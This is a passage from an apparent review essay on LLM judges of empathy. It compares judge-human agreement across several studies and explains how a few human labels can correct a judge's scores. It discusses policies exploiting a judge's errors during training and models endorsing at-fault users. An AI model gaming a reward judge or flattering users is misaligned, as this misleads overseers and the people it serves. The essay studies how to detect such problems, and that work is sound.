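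The team did not retrain with a rebalanced rubric, so the explanation is plausible but untested. The instructions for judging without a rubric told the models to score a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one, which may have favoured the base model. No person read the two sets of answers to check which verdict was right.

EPITOME has the same imbalance in an extreme form, because all three of its components reward something the reply contains. Training a policy on the total score would not penalize long-winded replies.

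### How closely judges match people

The panel in that study was a group of language models, which many projects use as judges in place of people. Two medical studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about whether this is safe.

Hasan, Epstein and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment*, used recordings from an earlier trial in which clinicians practised difficult conversations. Actors trained to play patients had rated how well the clinicians empowered the patient, spoke explicitly and showed empathy. GPT-5.4 applied the same criteria using transcripts alone. Its scores correlated with the human average at 0.76. Each human source's correlation with the average of the others ranged from 0.63 to 0.83, so the model did about as well as a typical human rater. It did worst on explicitness, at 0.43. The team had chosen GPT-5.4 from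 several candidates using these same ratings, which may inflate the result.

*EmplifAI* (She, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) studied short Japanese dialogues in which a supporter answers someone with a chronic illness. Four language models each wrote 100 dialogues. Gemini 2.5 Flash and three crowdworkers scored every dialogue from 1 to 5.

| Model that wrote the dialogues | Empathy, Gemini's score | Empathy, people's score | Correlation |
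|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (o3-pro) | 5.00 | 4.03 | could not be calculated |
| DeepSeek (32B) | 4.25 | 4.04 | 0.72 |
| LLM-jp, fine-tuned | 2.47 | 3.27 | 0.61 |
| Swallow, fine-tuned | 2.30 | 3.16 | 0.46 |

Gemini gave all 100 GPT dialogues full marks for empathy, so those scores could not be correlated with human ratings. People rated GPT and DeepSeek about equally. Gemini also scored whether each reply fitted the patient's exact emotion. Those scores varied slightly for GPT but had no significant correlation with people's scores.

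She and colleagues read the dialogues where the scores differed most. Human raters had marked GPT down for moving straight to solutions, for instance by pointing out the patient's mistake and saying there was still time to correct it. The raters wanted the supporter to recognise the distress first. When prompted to explain its scores, Gemini listed politeness, accuracy and suitable advice. A model's explanation of its own scoring is weak evidence, but the scores fit it. Gemini and the raters seem to have used different criteria for a good reply.

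The two studies can be reconciled, because a correlation tends to be lower when the items being scored differ less in quality. Hasan's judge scored conversations by human clinicians, whose skill varied a good deal. If their skill had varied half as much and the judge had made errors of the same size, the correlation of 0.76 would have fallen to about 0.5. She's judge also did fairly well on the weaker models, but failed on the one whose replies were all polished.

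As training improves a policy's replies, they also become more alike, which makes them harder for an automatic judge to tell apart. Once all the replies sampled for a message get the maximum score, GRPO gets no training signal from them, even if people could still see room for improvement.

Other checks vary just as widely. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), GPT-4o's empathy scores correlated at 0.72 with people's. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), which did not study empathy, reports a correlation of 0.58 for judging how well a generated image matched a target, but only 0.16 for a task that included rating how funny an acronym was. Automatic judges seem to do worst where the answer depends on personal taste.

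Some projects use no human validation. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) tests an empathy rubric by asking four other language models for an overall rating, and finds a correlation of 0.75. This shows that the rubric does not depend on one model's quirks. But models trained on similar text may share preferences, as human raters can, and adding another such model would not reveal this.

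### Work that people still have to do

Someone has to define the quality before a judge can measure it. In *From Generation to Collaboration*, Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026) asked language models which of two replies to a patient was more empathic, without defining empathy. They compared the answers with those of three men who had had the same prostate operation as the patients. The alignment scores were 0.55 and 0.57. The team lists the missing definition as a limitation.

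The choice of human raters matters too. The crowdworkers in She's study may have been right about what patients want, but the lay raters in the study by Chi and colleagues missed many endorsements. The two language models that scored replies in that study agreed substantially with its clinically trained raters, so adjusting the models to match the lay raters would have made them worse at finding endorsement.

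Someone also has to choose the simulated users. RLVER's 24.6% helps determine how often the model tells people who are at fault that they did nothing wrong. Real conversations could show what share of users want validation, but not how much influence those users should have over the replies everyone else gets.

The judge then needs checking on replies by the trained model. Checks done beforehand can go out of date, because training favours whatever replies the judge overrates. The human checks in these studies differ in size and in what people looked at:

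| Study | Who checked | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Two students | 150 replies, from both original and trained models |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Medical and science experts | About 3,200 rubric marks in each field, on replies by GPT-4 models |
| Hasan and colleagues | 13 actors who played patients and 4 who watched recordings | Clinicians' practice conversations |
| She and colleagues | Three crowdworkers per dialogue | 100 dialogues from each of four models |
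| Luo and colleagues | Three patients | Pairs of replies, one by a physician and one by a model |

Mahmoud's check is by far the largest, but it included no replies from the policies in the experiment. Zhang's check is small, but it is the only one of the five that covers a model trained on an automatic reward.

Finally, someone has to find out what happens to users later. An automatic judge cannot detect from a reply whether the person signed the severance papers that night or told their family. Simulations cannot provide this information either, because a language model would also generate what the simulated users did later.

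### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

A judge's scores can be unsafe to use on their own even when they agree closely with human labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a developer instructs a model to write more plainly. Its answers improve by 1.5 points out of 25, but they also get shorter, and the judge gives higher scores to long answers. The judge's scores therefore show no improvement, although their agreement with human labels is 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

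Judges can also produce differences that do not exist. In Arawjo's simulations with numerical scores, false findings were most common when agreement was high, probably because even a small bias looks statistically significant when a judge has little random error. With yes-or-no labels, higher kappas reduced the risk, but one biased judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false findings about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

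The remedy is to have people label a random sample and use it to correct the judge. In its simplest form,

corrected average = judge's average over all replies + average of (human score − judge's score) over the sample

Suppose an LLM judge gives 1,000 replies an average of 4.6 out of 5 for empathy. People score a random 50 of those replies at 3.9 on average, while the judge gave the same 50 an average of 4.5. The judge's average on this sample is 0.6 higher than people's, so the corrected average for all 1,000 replies is 4.6 − 0.6 = 4.0. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also describes a correction of this kind, with confidence intervals.

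The judge's scores still add information, and the amount depends on their correlation with human scores, ρ. If people label n replies out of N, the result is about as precise as one from

n / [1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N)]

human labels alone. With 50 labels, 1,000 replies and the 0.76 from Hasan's study, that comes to 110 labels, so the judge more than doubles the value of the human work. With the 0.16 from the acronym task it comes to 51. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition, and advises against using a judge at all if ρ² is below about 0.2. The labels must not be ones that the developer used to tune the judge, since it would then look more accurate than it is.

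Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human labels a study needs. A study that would need n* human labels without a judge still needs at least n* × (1 − ρ²) with unlimited judge scores. Kim also recommends collecting more human labels where the judge predicts people poorly, and cites the uneven agreement that Kumar and colleagues found across their 21 questions. A developer following this advice would use more of their human labels to assess whether a reply dismisses someone's emotions, which Gemini judged badly, and fewer to assess whether it encourages them to talk.

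These methods correct the average score of replies that have already been generated, but not the rewards a policy receives during training. The policy can therefore exploit the judge's errors thousands of times before anyone checks a sample of its replies.

### How much checking is enough

Suppose a developer wanted to use human labels alone to detect a rise in endorsement of at-fault posters from 34% to 42%, roughly the effect of RLVER's own mix in Zhang's study. For the usual 80% chance of detecting it, the developer would need labels for about 570 replies from each of the two models. With a judge as accurate as Zhang's, Kim's formula lowers the minimum to about 190. Testing both models on the same posts, as Zhang's team did, would reduce it further. The 150 replies in Zhang's study were enough to show that the judges could recognise endorsement, but far too few to detect the shift without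 the judges.

Those calculations apply only if the developer already knows to look for endorsement. To find a problem nobody has thought of, people have to read replies without a checklist. If 150 randomly chosen replies contain no instance of a fault, it could still occur in up to 2% of all replies, which may be too many for a chatbot with millions of users.

Nobody has measured how quickly an automatic judge of empathy becomes unreliable as a model is trained against it. Researchers could train one model on an automatic reward and save a copy every 25 steps, as Mahmoud's team did. Experts and people who have been in the users' situation would label about 1,000 replies from each copy. The test messages would come from users who are at fault and users who are not, with and without a request for honesty. The researchers could then draw samples of 30, 100 or 300 labeled replies and check which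 sample sizes would have led a developer to stop training at the same point as the full set. They would need to repeat this with several judges, mixes of users and training runs, since Zhang's results varied between runs that differed only in their random starting point.

If the judge agreed with people as closely on replies from the last copy as on replies from the first, one careful check before training would be enough for that kind of reward, and supporters of automation would be largely right. If agreement fell steadily, developers could use the rate of decline to decide how often people need to check. If it fell suddenly, after many steps without visible problems, no fixed schedule would be safe, and developers would need people to read replies throughout training.
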